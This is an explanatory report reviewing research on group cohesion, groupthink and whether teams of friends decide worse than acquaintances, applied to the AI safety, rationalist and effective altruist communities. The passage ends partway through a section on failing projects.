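# Friendship, shared work and decision quality in the AI safety community

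## What are social-emotional cohesion, task cohesion and groupthink?

Group cohesion is whatever makes the members of a group want to stay in it and act together. Psychologists have studied it since at least 1950 and still disagree about whether it helps groups. Members of a cohesive group may get more done, but they may also talk each other into mistakes. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" for this second possibility in 1971. Both possibilities matter to the AI safety community, the people who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, because many of them also share a social circle.

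Two hypothetical research teams are each a year into a project that is going badly, and each has to decide this week whether to drop it. The members of one team are close friends who share a house, and the project was the pet idea of the friend everyone likes best. The members of the other barely know each other outside the office, but all of them took the job because the work seemed important. Friendship might make the first team's decision worse, because nobody wants to tell a friend that the idea has failed, or better, because friends can be blunt where near-strangers stay polite. The second team may also struggle, since people who gave up better-paid jobs for a cause may be the last to admit that their part of it isn't working.

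### What holds a group together

In 1950 the psychologist Leon Festinger described cohesion as "the resultant forces which are acting on the members to stay in a group", which covers almost any motive for staying. Mullen and Copper (1995), in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, trace three components of cohesion to work that Festinger published in 1950 with Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back. Social-emotional cohesion is members' liking for one another (experimenters often call it interpersonal attraction), task cohesion is their shared commitment to the group's work, and group pride is the value they place on the standing that membership gives them. The friends in the example have mostly social-emotional cohesion and the near-strangers mostly task cohesion. A team whose members care little for the project or each other, but are proud of where they work, has group pride.

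Schachter wrote in 1951 that cohesion has the same consequences whether it comes from friendship, the activity or prestige, but an experiment Back ran that year suggests that the consequences differ. Back gave people a reason to value their group (liking, a goal or prestige), then had them write stories from pictures, discuss the stories and write them again. Two early critics, Gross and Martin, pointed out that the correlations between Back's three indices of cohesion ranged from −0.37 to 0.69, so a group could score high on one index and low on another.

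Tziner (1982), in *Differential Effects of Group Cohesiveness Types*, took up their objection and divided cohesion in two. Where cohesion is socio-emotional, members want each other's company, and the task is an occasion for it. Where it is instrumental, they need each other to get something that none of them could get alone. Back's timings fit this division rather well. Groups with strong mutual liking talked for 449 seconds on average, against 412.5 where liking was weak. Among groups with a shared task the pattern ran the other way: 321 seconds where cohesion was strong and 415.5 where it was weak. Tziner's explanation is that friends talk because talking is what they came for, while people with a job to do stop once they have what they need. (Tziner's reading of another of Back's measures, how readily members accepted each other's suggestions, is less convincing. It treats a low score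 as rejection when comparing strong with weak cohesion, and as acceptance when comparing friends with task groups.)

Tziner predicted that groups of friends would talk informally, share speaking time evenly and press one another to agree about ideas and attitudes in general. Groups held together by a task would defer to a dominant member, become hostile to people who slow the work down, and demand agreement mainly where the work requires it. Tziner offered these predictions for other researchers to test.

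Instrumental cohesion is broader than task cohesion. Tziner includes prestige in it because prestige is something people can get from a group, and a salary would count for the same reason. A researcher who stays for the pay and prestige has an instrumental bond to the team, even if they don't care whether its project succeeds. Mullen and Copper's three components are therefore the better guide to a field where a job can offer money and status as well as a mission.

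### Groupthink as a chain

In *Groupthink*, Janis set out to explain how able people had made terrible decisions: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. John F. Kennedy's advisers were too capable for stupidity to be the explanation. Janis blamed groupthink, a way of thinking that takes over when members of a cohesive group want to agree so much that they stop appraising their options realistically.

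*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes the theory as a chain from conditions to outcome, starting with a cohesive group. Faults in how the group works raise the risk of groupthink: it has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of weighing choices, and its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also raises the risk, whether from an outside threat with little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan, or from low self-esteem after a recent failure. Under these conditions members start to seek concurrence, which means they care more about agreeing than about getting the answer right. Eight symptoms follow, and Janis illustrated each from the historical cases.

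| Symptom | What members do | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Feel safe from obvious dangers | Admiral Kimmel, on hearing that his staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, joked that they might be rounding Honolulu |
| Rationalisation | Explain warnings away | Some of Lyndon Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks; if not, another four would do it |
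| Belief in the group's morality | Skip the ethical questions | Senator Fulbright set out his misgivings about the Cuban invasion, and Kennedy moved to the next item |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Assume the enemy is weak, stupid or evil | Kennedy's advisers thought obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force |
| Pressure on dissenters | Make doubters pay a social price | Johnson greeted Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
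| Self-censorship | Keep doubts to themselves | Arthur Schlesinger objected to the invasion in a memorandum but hardly spoke up in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement | Kennedy and two senior colleagues held very different assumptions about the invasion plan without discussing them |
| Mindguarding | Shield the group from bad news | Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pushing |

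Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink* classifies self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, the illusion of unanimity and mindguarding as pressures toward uniformity. Affection between members would most plausibly show in these symptoms of groupthink.

The symptoms then impair how the group makes decisions. Members consider few options, often only two. They do not re-examine their first choice when new risks appear, or reconsider the options they rejected. They fail to consult experts, and they favor facts that support their choice and make no contingency plans. Some separate evidence links this faulty process to poor decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a study of 19 international crises in which Janis and two colleagues found that decisions with more of these defects tended to turn out worse for American interests.

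Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, as Esser notes. His main principle was that the more "amiability and esprit de corps there is" among policy-makers, the greater the danger of groupthink. But he thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink, not sufficient. Nearly the same people who approved the Bay of Pigs invasion handled the Cuban missile crisis well in 1962, after Kennedy had changed how they worked.

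Janis thought that members who feel accepted by their group conform less out of fear, which makes it easier to speak freely. But he also thought that the closer the group, the stronger each member's own reluctance to create disunity, and the easier it becomes to believe sincerely in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. On this account, the friends with the failing project would honestly think it still had a chance, rather than keeping doubts to themselves.

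Janis did not say which kind of cohesion leads to groupthink. Amiability is liking, but esprit de corps is closer to pride in the group. In 1974, Bertram Raven examined Richard Nixon's White House during the Watergate cover-up and found most of the symptoms of groupthink among men who did not much like each other but shared a loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong. Janis replied that Raven had looked at twelve men when only five made the crucial decisions, and that relations among those five were good at the time. The theory is hard to test if one can rescue it by redefining the group. According to *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), experimenters have mostly taken cohesion to mean mutual liking. This at least gives them a variable they can manipulate.

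Tests of groupthink theory's whole causal chain have given it little support. Aldag, a long-standing critic of the theory, cites an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000. Two were supported, and seven had significant results in the opposite direction.

### Decisions, symptoms and output

Once the two teams have decided, there are several ways to ask how it went, and they can give different answers.

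Decision quality is how good a choice is by an outside standard. Esser and colleagues ran two experiments using an exercise called Lost at Sea, in which a group ranks the items left after a fire on a ship by their value for survival. The experimenters then compare the group's ranking with one by experts. For the failing project, the standard might be what independent reviewers with all the facts would have advised.

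Symptoms of groupthink are harder to measure, because most of them are private feelings and researchers have to ask the members about them. The questionnaires are not good. The Groupthink Index, for example, has five questions for each symptom, and Esser reports that the internal consistency of each set ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 means the answers are perfectly consistent with each other.

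Members' reports about their group can also be misleading about the quality of its decision. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues asked 60 groups of three students to advise on an assembly line where one ageing worker was holding up the rest, and rated each solution from 1 to 7. To create cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups a name and name tags and had them list what they had in common. To create threat, they told some groups that recordings of dysfunctional discussions would be used in training courses. Cohesive groups under threat averaged 2.39, while groups under threat without the cohesion treatment averaged 3.87. Janis would expect this difference, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, at 2.32. Members of the cohesive groups reported less discomfort about raising disagreements, and the reported symptoms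 of groupthink were not concentrated in the cohesive groups under threat. Turner and colleagues had suspected this might happen, because a group that lets a doubter object on small points can sincerely report that it welcomes dissent. The cohesion treatment was meant to create group identification, not friendship. Group identification means that people value one another as fellow members, whether or not they are friends.

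Output is how much a group gets done, or how well it does an assigned job, such as how accurately a bomber crew hits its targets or how much a factory team saves in costs. Mullen and Copper combined 66 tests, covering 8,702 people, and found that more cohesive groups performed somewhat better. Commitment to the task accounted for most of the link, while liking and group pride accounted for little. Their data also suggest that success increases cohesion more than cohesion increases success. Good output is not evidence that the work was worth doing, since a team can be very productive on a project it should have dropped.

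### How to read a pooled result

Mullen and Copper's paper is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier studies statistically. Since those studies use different tasks and scales, the analyst first converts each result into a common unit, an effect size. A widely used one is Cohen's d. To calculate it, as McLeod (2019) explains, one subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other and divides by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their averages:

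d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Suppose that teams of friends average 4.0 on a seven-point scale of decision quality, teams of strangers average 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d is −0.5, meaning the friends' decisions are worse by half a standard deviation. The statistician Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but according to Scientifically Sound's *Cohen's d* (2017), he offered these labels reluctantly, for use when no better basis exists. The labels are loose. For example, Mullen and Copper call their correlation of 0.248 small, but for two groups of equal size it is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, which Cohen called medium.

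A moderator is a feature of the studies or groups that changes the size or direction of an effect. Group size is one example, since Mullen and Copper found a stronger link between cohesion and output in smaller groups. Moderators matter most when the average effect is near zero, because harm in some studies may be cancelling out benefit in others. Esser reports a possible example from a 1994 meta-analysis of nine groupthink experiments, which found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality but signs of harm where cohesion meant liking. This pattern suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because studies that differ in the kind of cohesion they create usually differ in other ways too.

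### The communities in question

The AI safety community includes researchers inside AI companies, staff of non-profits and university groups, government officials, and funders of some of this work. The term also covers the social circles that many of these people share. The community has no membership list, and some people who do the work would not use the label.

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better and hold more accurate beliefs. Its best-known online forum is LessWrong, where AI is a constant subject. Rationalists also meet in person at local gatherings, and some live together, notably around San Francisco Bay.

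Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They support work on global poverty, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The movement includes grant-makers, charities, career advisers and local groups, so a person may know it as a circle of friends, an employer or a source of funds. The effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities overlap only partly. An engineer can spend a career making AI systems safer without ever socializing with rationalists, and many effective altruists work on malaria.

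## Does cohesion based on friendship lead to worse decisions?

The idea that friendship is the harmful kind of cohesion rests on one small meta-analysis that Esser describes, which pooled nine groupthink experiments. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) found that cohesion made no significant difference to decision quality on average.

The results varied between studies, though. Cohesion harmed decisions more the more it consisted of liking, and less the more it consisted of commitment to the task or pride in the group. It also harmed decisions in groups with directive leaders, who press for their own preferred option, and did more harm in larger groups. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's unclear whether they are large enough to matter to someone putting a team together.

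In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) called a meta-analysis of groupthink research tempting but infeasible, because there were too few studies, their methods varied too much and many of them had problems. Choi and Kim (1999) later cited Mullen et al. for the view that the effect of cohesion was "still inconclusive", which is a fairer summary than saying that friends make bad decisions.

### Scoring a bond for liking

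Testing whether liking is what harms decisions requires an estimate of how much liking each experiment created. Mullen and Copper describe their method in their companion paper on cohesion and output, and the 1994 results appear to rest on the same kind of scores. Four judges read how each experimenter had tried to make groups cohesive, then rated the treatment from 0 to 100 for liking, task commitment and group pride. The judges largely agreed about liking, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their ratings, but less about commitment (0.60) and pride (0.47).

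The judges rated what they expected each treatment to do, so a high score for liking doesn't show that members actually liked each other. Many treatments also did more than one thing. In an experiment J. A. Courtright published in 1978, some groups heard that their members had similar attitudes and should do well on the task. Others heard that their attitudes were incompatible and that they need not worry about the task. The judges scored this treatment 50 for liking and 34 for task commitment. If the groups described as compatible had decided badly, nobody could have told whether the cause was the liking or the expectation of doing well.

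When treatments mix several components of cohesion like this, one component can appear to influence the results when it doesn't. Across the experiments in Mullen and Copper's paper, treatments that scored higher for liking seemed to raise output more, with a correlation of 0.27. But those treatments also tended to score higher for commitment and pride, and when Mullen and Copper removed the overlap, the correlation fell to 0.03. The 1994 abstract mentions no such adjustment. If the treatments in those nine studies that scored high for liking scored low for task commitment, the low commitment could have caused some of the apparent harm from friendship.

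### Comparing studies and comparing groups

Suppose one experimenter compares groups of friends with groups of strangers on a case about a failing school. Another tries to build cohesion by offering half the groups a prize, and gives everyone a ranking exercise. Cohesion hurts decisions in the first experiment but not in the second. Liking could be the reason, but so could differences in the task, leaders, students or scoring. Random assignment within a well-run experiment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the cohesion treatment, but the experimenters were not randomly assigned to use friends or a prize.

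Mullen et al. looked at five features across nine studies: liking, task commitment, pride, directive leadership and group size. The studies also differed in many ways that nobody coded, so it is hard to tell which differences explain the results.

The significance tests in this kind of meta-analysis also need care. Among 31 results based on questionnaires, Mullen and Copper found that the link between cohesion and output was slightly weaker where the questionnaire asked more about liking. The correlation was only −0.13, yet they report a p-value of 0.006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If the 31 results are treated as 31 data points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. The two estimates differ because Mullen and Copper's test allows for random variation among the participants in each study, but not for all the other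 ways in which the studies differ. Mullen et al. probably used the same test in 1994, since the two papers share a first author. If so, even a highly significant result for liking would be a poor guide to what the next study would find.

Experimenters can avoid these problems by varying the suspected moderator themselves. Two teams did this in the 1950s by giving some groups a high standard of performance and others a low one. When Mullen and Copper combined the results, cohesive groups did better than less cohesive ones under the high standard (a correlation of 0.27) and worse under the low standard (−0.29). Since the same experimenters ran both conditions, the difference in standards very likely reversed the effect. Averaging the two conditions would have given a correlation near zero.

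For liking, the nearest equivalent with an objective score is an experiment that Zaccaro and McCoy published in 1988. They varied interpersonal and task cohesion in groups of four, using a task on which one member with the right answer can be enough for the group to succeed. The judges' ratings make it possible to pick out comparisons where mainly one kind of cohesion differed:

| Judges' score for liking | Judges' score for task commitment | Correlation between cohesion and performance |
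|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 36 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 46 | 0.27 |

Groups whose members liked each other more performed slightly worse in one comparison and slightly better in another, and neither difference is reliably different from zero. Groups that were more committed to the task performed better in all three comparisons, though one of those differences is also small enough to be due to chance. These findings fit Mullen and Copper's overall result for output, and give no real support to the idea that liking is harmful.

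In 1993 Bernthal and Insko ran an experiment that separated the effects of social-emotional cohesion from those of task cohesion, using groups with each combination of high and low levels of the two. But they measured the symptoms of groupthink that members perceived, not the quality of the groups' decisions. Members' perceptions can be a poor guide to decision quality. In the assembly-line experiment by Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, but their members' reports of symptoms did not distinguish them from the other groups.

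### Friends, classmates and compatible strangers

Esser reviews seven laboratory studies of groupthink that created or measured cohesion. They probably overlap heavily with the nine in the meta-analysis.

Only M. L. Flowers, in 1977, set out to compare friends with strangers. Flowers put students into groups of four and gave each group a leader trained either to invite ideas or to push a single idea. The groups had to advise an elite high school with money problems, a possible strike and an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member had some information the others lacked, so the number of facts mentioned showed how much members had shared. Groups with open leaders mentioned more facts and proposed more solutions. Friendship made no difference to either, or to how free members felt to express their opinions. Flowers had expected friends with a pushy leader to do worst. They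 didn't, and Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might be better without cohesion as a critical variable.

C. R. Leana found the opposite of what Janis predicted. In an experiment published in 1985, Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks, and gave each group 20 minutes to decide whom a company in trouble should lay off. Members again held some information that others in their group lacked, and the classmates shared more of it than the strangers did. The classmates may have learned during the course that they could speak up in front of each other. But classmates aren't necessarily friends, so this is better evidence about familiarity than about affection.

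Leana also varied how the leaders behaved. Groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it. Their members were going along with the leader rather than being persuaded, since they privately agreed with the solution less than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

Courtright asked groups of students to find the best way to recruit new students to the University of Iowa. Courtright told some groups that arguing is the best way to solve a problem, told others to cooperate because time was short, and told the rest only the time limit. Cohesive groups told to cooperate voiced the least disagreement, as Janis's theory predicts, but their proposals were not rated worse. Five raters scored the proposals for effectiveness, feasibility, creativity and two other qualities, and the correlation between cohesion and performance was 0.02. The raters agreed with each other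 only moderately, so they could have missed a small difference. Courtright still concluded that the theory was essentially correct, even though it predicts worse decisions and the experiment didn't find them.

The best experimental support for Janis comes from Callaway and Esser (1984), but it appeared only after they changed the analysis. They told some groups that their members were compatible and others that they were not, and instructed half the groups to consider the alternatives fully. The groups then did the Lost at Sea ranking and a puzzle called Horse Trader. Neither treatment affected the quality of their answers. Callaway and Esser then re-sorted the groups into low, medium and high cohesion according to members' own reports. Groups with medium cohesion made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups that had received no such instructions tended to make the worst decisions, disagreed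 little and felt confident.

If this is right, some closeness helps a group but a lot of it hurts, so an experiment that compares only high and low cohesion could easily find no effect. But there are good reasons for doubt. According to Aldag and Fuller, only Lost at Sea produced the pattern that supports this. Callaway and Esser thought Horse Trader was a poor test because its one correct answer becomes obvious straight away. More seriously, sorting groups by how close their members say they feel loses the benefit of random assignment. Members may say they feel close because their discussion went smoothly, and a discussion can go smoothly because nobody noticed the mistake.

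Two other studies add little about friendship. Fodor and Smith, in 1982, tried to create cohesion by offering a reward to the best group, and it changed nothing they measured. Moorhead and Montanari, in 1986, measured cohesion by questionnaire among business students in a competitive management game. More cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and discussed more alternatives. (Reviewers disagree about another of their results. Esser reports that cohesive teams discouraged dissent more. Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion had a positive effect on dissent, and count this against Janis. Both are probably describing the same number, since the questionnaire's dissent scale measured how much a team discouraged it.)

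The seven studies look different once they are sorted by whether anyone scored the decisions:

| Study | Source of cohesion | Were decisions scored? | Cohesion and decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Friendship | No | Unknown |
| Leana | 15 weeks of classwork together | No | Unknown |
| Fodor and Smith | Chance of a reward | No | Unknown |
| Courtright | Being told that members were compatible | Yes | No effect |
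| Callaway and Esser | Being told that members were compatible | Yes | No effect as planned; medium cohesion best after re-sorting |
| Moorhead and Montanari | Measured by questionnaire | Yes | No direct effect listed in Esser's review |
| Turner and colleagues | Group names, name tags and a list of things in common | Yes | Worse under threat, better without it |

The one experiment with real friends did not measure decision quality. Turner and colleagues wrote in 1992 that six earlier experiments had produced no evidence of worse decisions under groupthink conditions, but four of the six could not have shown whether cohesion made decisions worse. Three are the unscored studies at the top of the table. In the fourth, a 1985 follow-up by Callaway, Marriott and Esser, all the groups were highly cohesive, so there were no less cohesive groups for comparison. In the other two, by Courtright and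 by Callaway and Esser, the cohesive groups were people who had just been told they ought to get along.

Mullen et al. may have had better studies among their nine, or they may have counted things like the number of solutions as decision quality. Either way, much of the "interpersonal attraction" in the meta-analysis probably came from instructions to people who barely knew each other, such as telling students that a questionnaire had matched them. That is very different from being friends for ten years or sharing a house.

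Group size hardly varied either. Turner and colleagues used groups of three, Flowers and Courtright used groups of four, and Fodor and Smith used groups of five. If the other studies used similar sizes, the finding that cohesion does more harm in larger groups comes from comparing groups of three to five people, so it is weak evidence about an organisation with fifty staff.

Aldag and Fuller object more broadly that the experiments used only students and hypothetical or simulated decisions, and left out lasting power relationships. This matters especially for friendship. Friends can quickly forget a disagreement about a fictional school. In the example of the housemates with a failing project, a member who argues for dropping it is rejecting something a friend has worked on for a year, and will see that friend at breakfast. The experiments remove most of what makes it hard to disagree with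 a friend, so they could easily miss harm that occurs outside the laboratory. They could also miss benefits, for example if old friends have learned how to argue without falling out.

The evidence against directive leadership is stronger. Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana all found that groups considered fewer options or shared fewer facts under leaders who were directive or had a strong need for power, and Richardson found something similar in 1994. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is partly true by definition, since a leader who closes down discussion will get less discussion. Mullen et al. found that directive leadership combined with cohesion was harmful, but there is less evidence for this. Turner and Pratkanis note that directive leaders limited discussion in the experiments, but that the effect did not depend on how cohesive the group was.

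### Evidence from real decisions

Historical cases have the high stakes and long relationships that experiments lack. According to Esser, the most rigorous study of them is a 1992 paper by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. They used accounts from books and articles about ten decisions, including the seven that Janis had analysed. For each account, they ranked a standard set of statements about group dynamics by how well each one fitted. They then compared this ranking with the one that a perfect example of groupthink would produce, and with those for other kinds of good and bad decision-making.

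The comparison supported Janis's classification of his seven cases, five as groupthink and two as careful decision-making. It also added Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany to the groupthink cases. Janis's causal explanation received less support. When Tetlock and colleagues tested it statistically, faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted defective decision-making. Cohesion was only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and they suggested a simpler model that leaves out cohesion.

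This result is perhaps only weak evidence against cohesion as a cause. Nearly all the groups Janis picked were cohesive. When Clark McCauley re-examined eight of their decisions in 1989, he judged that every one came from a cohesive group, including the two that avoided groupthink. If all the groups are cohesive, cohesion cannot explain why some failed. It could still be necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, as Janis believed. The historians also knew how each decision had turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know of a bad outcome infer a bad process.

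Raven's analysis of Watergate is a bigger problem for Janis, because it suggests that groupthink may not require liking at all. Raven attributed the groupthink among Nixon's subordinates to their wish to belong and to low political self-esteem, since none of them had ever won an election. Paul 't Hart reached a similar view of the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. He argued that strong ties to the leader were enough, because officials complied in advance with what they thought Reagan wanted. In this report's terms, both groups had something closer to group pride than to friendship. Mullen et al. found that pride was associated with less harm to decisions, but in laboratory groups, where no student's career depended on staying in the group.

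A cohesive group can also decide carefully. In 1992, Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean. They judged that it met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink, including cohesion, but showed none of the symptoms. They mainly credited the jury's methodical procedures. A single jury is weak evidence, but the result agrees with Tetlock and colleagues, and with Callaway and Esser's study, in which highly cohesive groups tended to do worst when they had no instructions for weighing alternatives.

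### How far the finding can be trusted

Friendship could still do modest harm or bring a modest benefit, despite the null average. An experimenter needs about 64 groups in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5, and Turner and colleagues had 60 groups spread over four conditions. Pooling nine studies helps, but the abstract of the 1994 paper gives no range of plausible values for the average effect.

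The result for liking is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis, because the comparison behind it is weak. It fits Janis's worry that people who are fond of each other will avoid disunity, and it would be unwise to ignore it. But it cannot show that friends make worse decisions than colleagues who only share a goal, because the studies behind it seem to include almost no friends whose decisions anyone scored. The comparison gives even less reason to think that task cohesion protects a group. Studies with more task commitment showed less harm, but that does not mean the commitment improved decisions, and commitment to a project might itself make people slow to abandon it.

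An outsider who learns that one of the two teams with failing projects consists of friends should therefore be only slightly less confident in that team's decision. It would be more useful to know whether the person who proposed the project runs the meeting, and whether the team has a method for comparing the project with its alternatives.

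## Do friends work and decide better or worse than acquaintances?

Groups of friends tend to get more done than groups of acquaintances, but they don't seem to be better at finding the best answer to a problem. This evidence comes from studies of people who were friends before the research began. The groupthink experiments included almost no such people.

*Friends With Performance Benefits* (Chung, Lount and colleagues, 2018) combined 26 studies covering 1,016 groups. Groups of friends performed better than groups of acquaintances (d = 0.31). If scores follow a bell curve, a random group of friends would beat a random group of acquaintances about 59% of the time. Friends did better on tasks where the aim was to produce as much as possible, but had no advantage on tasks that called for a single answer or for high quality.

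Producing as much as possible can be mental work. Ohio State University's press release, *Teams work better with a little help from your friends* (2017), reports that friends had an advantage on both physical and mental tasks, and at all ages. In *Friends With Unexpected Benefits*, the group researcher Nadira Faber says friends should do well at collecting as much money as possible for charity, but friendship neither helps nor hurts a team solving a mathematical puzzle. Deciding whether to drop a failing project is more like solving the puzzle, so on this evidence the housemates in the earlier example should decide about as well as anyone else.

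Seunghoo Chung, who led the meta-analysis, thinks that friends keep each other motivated when they have to produce a lot quickly, and that they divide work well because they know each other's strengths. Chung's co-author Robert Lount suggests that people who aren't friends may argue more constructively about a proposed solution, which would cancel out friends' advantage on problems with a best answer. These are plausible guesses, but as Faber notes, the meta-analysis shows that friendship helps without showing why.

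Faber concludes that working with friends helps in many cases and is harmless in the others. The claim that it is harmless is too strong, because failing to find an advantage doesn't show that there is no difference, and harm on some of these tasks could have cancelled out benefits on others. Faber's comparison of kinds of task also has the same weakness as Mullen et al.'s comparison of kinds of cohesion, since studies that set different tasks probably differ in other ways too. Even so, Faber's meta-analysis of 26 studies with real friends and clear measures of performance deserves more weight than the one of nine groupthink experiments.

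The size of the average benefit is less certain than a single figure suggests. *Do Friends Perform Better?* (Chung, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, reported a d of 0.45 from 24 studies and 924 teams. The later version had two more studies and 92 more groups, and reported 0.31. The extra studies could hardly explain that drop by themselves, because if every group counted equally, the 92 extra groups would need an average d of about −1.1. Chung and colleagues probably also changed which studies they included or how they calculated the effects. Both versions found that the benefit depended on whether the task rewarded quantity, so that result is a little more trustworthy than the average.

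### Larger groups

Chung and colleagues found that friendship helped more in larger groups. This seems to conflict with Mullen et al., who found that cohesion harmed decisions more in larger groups.

Both could be right, because they measured different things. People raising money together can slack off more easily in a large group, but may be less willing to if it means letting friends down. In a group that has to agree on something, each additional friend is one more person a dissenter might upset. So as a group grows, friendship could improve output more but also do more harm to decisions.

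The choice of outcome can't explain all of the disagreement about size. Mullen and Copper studied output, as Chung and colleagues mostly did, yet they found that the link between cohesion and performance was weaker in larger groups. The correlation between a group's size and the strength of the link was −0.25 among real groups, which had between 3 and 20 members, and −0.58 among artificial groups.

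The way researchers compare groups may account for more of it. Mullen and Copper expected both liking and performance to be low in most large groups, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. Comparing six friends with six acquaintances avoids this problem because the two groups differ in friendship by design.

The groups Chung and colleagues studied were also about as small as those in the groupthink experiments. According to the press release, the 1,016 groups had 3,467 participants in total, an average of 3.4 per group, so a "larger" group probably had five or six people.

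### Decisions and scattered facts

Unlike the groupthink researchers, Jehn and Shah (1997) scored the decisions of real friends. Their experiment, *Interpersonal relationships and task performance*, compared friends with acquaintances in 53 groups of three. Friends did better on both a decision-making task and a motor task, which Jehn and Shah put down to greater commitment and cooperation. Critical evaluation and keeping track of the task also improved decisions, while positive communication helped explain the friends' advantage on the motor task.

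This result counts against the view that friendship spoils judgement, but it comes from one fairly small experiment. With 53 groups split about evenly, the difference between friends and acquaintances had to be at least 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the true effect. Chung and colleagues found no advantage for friends when they pooled tasks that called for quality. Jehn and Shah also measured commitment and cooperation rather than varying them, so some groups may have felt committed because the task was going well.

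Other decisions are hard because no single member of the group has all the facts. Psychologists study these with unshared-information tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only if members mention facts that the others don't know.

Suppose three detectives suspect a cook and a gardener. All three know the same two facts that point to the gardener, and each also knows one fact pointing to the cook that the other two have not heard. On what each knows alone, all three would vote against the gardener. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three facts against the cook and two against the gardener. Discussion does not reliably solve the problem, because groups tend to spend their time on facts that everyone already knows.

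In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996) gave a murder mystery to groups of three. In some groups all three members knew each other, in some all were strangers, and in some two knew each other and the third was a stranger. In half the experiment, all members had the same clues. In the other half, each member also had several clues that nobody else had.

| Who had the clues | Groups most likely to name the right suspect |
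|---|---|
| Everyone had all of them | Three strangers |
| Each member had some that the others lacked | Three familiar people, or two familiar people and a stranger |

Gruenfeld and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the groups worked. Strangers combined their individual opinions, like the detectives taking a vote. That works if each detective has all five facts, but fails if each has only three. Groups with familiar members pooled their information instead.

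The experiment's results are consistent with Leana's, in which classmates shared more of their private information than strangers did. They are less consistent with those of Flowers, in which friends and strangers mentioned about the same number of facts. Gruenfeld and colleagues' participants knew each other but were not necessarily friends. If the benefit comes from familiarity, colleagues who have shared an office for a year should get it too, even if they aren't friends.

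This matters for the failing project, where the important facts are likely to be scattered among the researchers. One may know that a key result won't replicate, and another that a rival group has solved the problem. The housemates might be good at sharing such facts, but so might the second team, who have now worked together for a year.

### Conformity

Janis's theory suggests that people go along with friends more readily than with strangers. McKelvey and Kerr found the opposite in *Differences in Conformity among Friends and Strangers* (1988). In their first experiment, four students at a time listened to a recording of static and said whether they could hear a tone. Three of the four were secretly working with the experimenters and gave the wrong answer on 12 of the 16 trials. The fourth student went along with them less often when the group were friends than when they were strangers.

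In the second experiment, students had to say whether a beam of light had moved. This time the person being tested faced either one accomplice or five. A single friend had as much influence as a single stranger, but people conformed less to five friends than to five strangers. If friendship made larger groups more prone to false agreement, people should have conformed more to the five friends.

We can learn little from the experiments about disagreements that could hurt someone's feelings. A friend who wrongly hears a tone in static has not spent a year working on that answer, and will hardly mind if you say you hear nothing. Some students may also have noticed that their friends were acting oddly, which would be harder to spot in strangers. Still, the results show that affection does not automatically make people conform.

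Wanting to get along may lead people to make worse decisions. In *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration*, Loyd, Wang and colleagues (2013) asked people to write down their thoughts before meeting a partner who disagreed with them. People who expected a partner from their own social group cared more about forming a good relationship and thought less about the two points of view. In another experiment, pairs from the same group prepared less and then did worse on a decision task. Loyd and colleagues suggest that cohesion may help with production tasks but hinder complex decisions.

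Their participants were about to meet for the first time, though, and people may be most careful to be agreeable when a relationship is new. That would also explain why strangers conformed more than friends in McKelvey and Kerr's study. If so, conformity is a bigger worry among new colleagues who hope to become friends than among people who have been friends for ten years. None of these experiments tested that directly.

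### Failing projects and arguments

*Cohesion and respect* (Thompson, Kray and Lind, 1998), the experiment closest to the dilemma of the failing project, found a danger in friendship, but only under one condition. It compared groups of long-time friends with groups of strangers. Authorities treated some groups of each kind with respect and others without it. Every group faced a social dilemma, in which each member gains by holding back but the group does best if everyone contributes, and an escalation dilemma, in which the group has to decide whether to commit more to a losing course of action.

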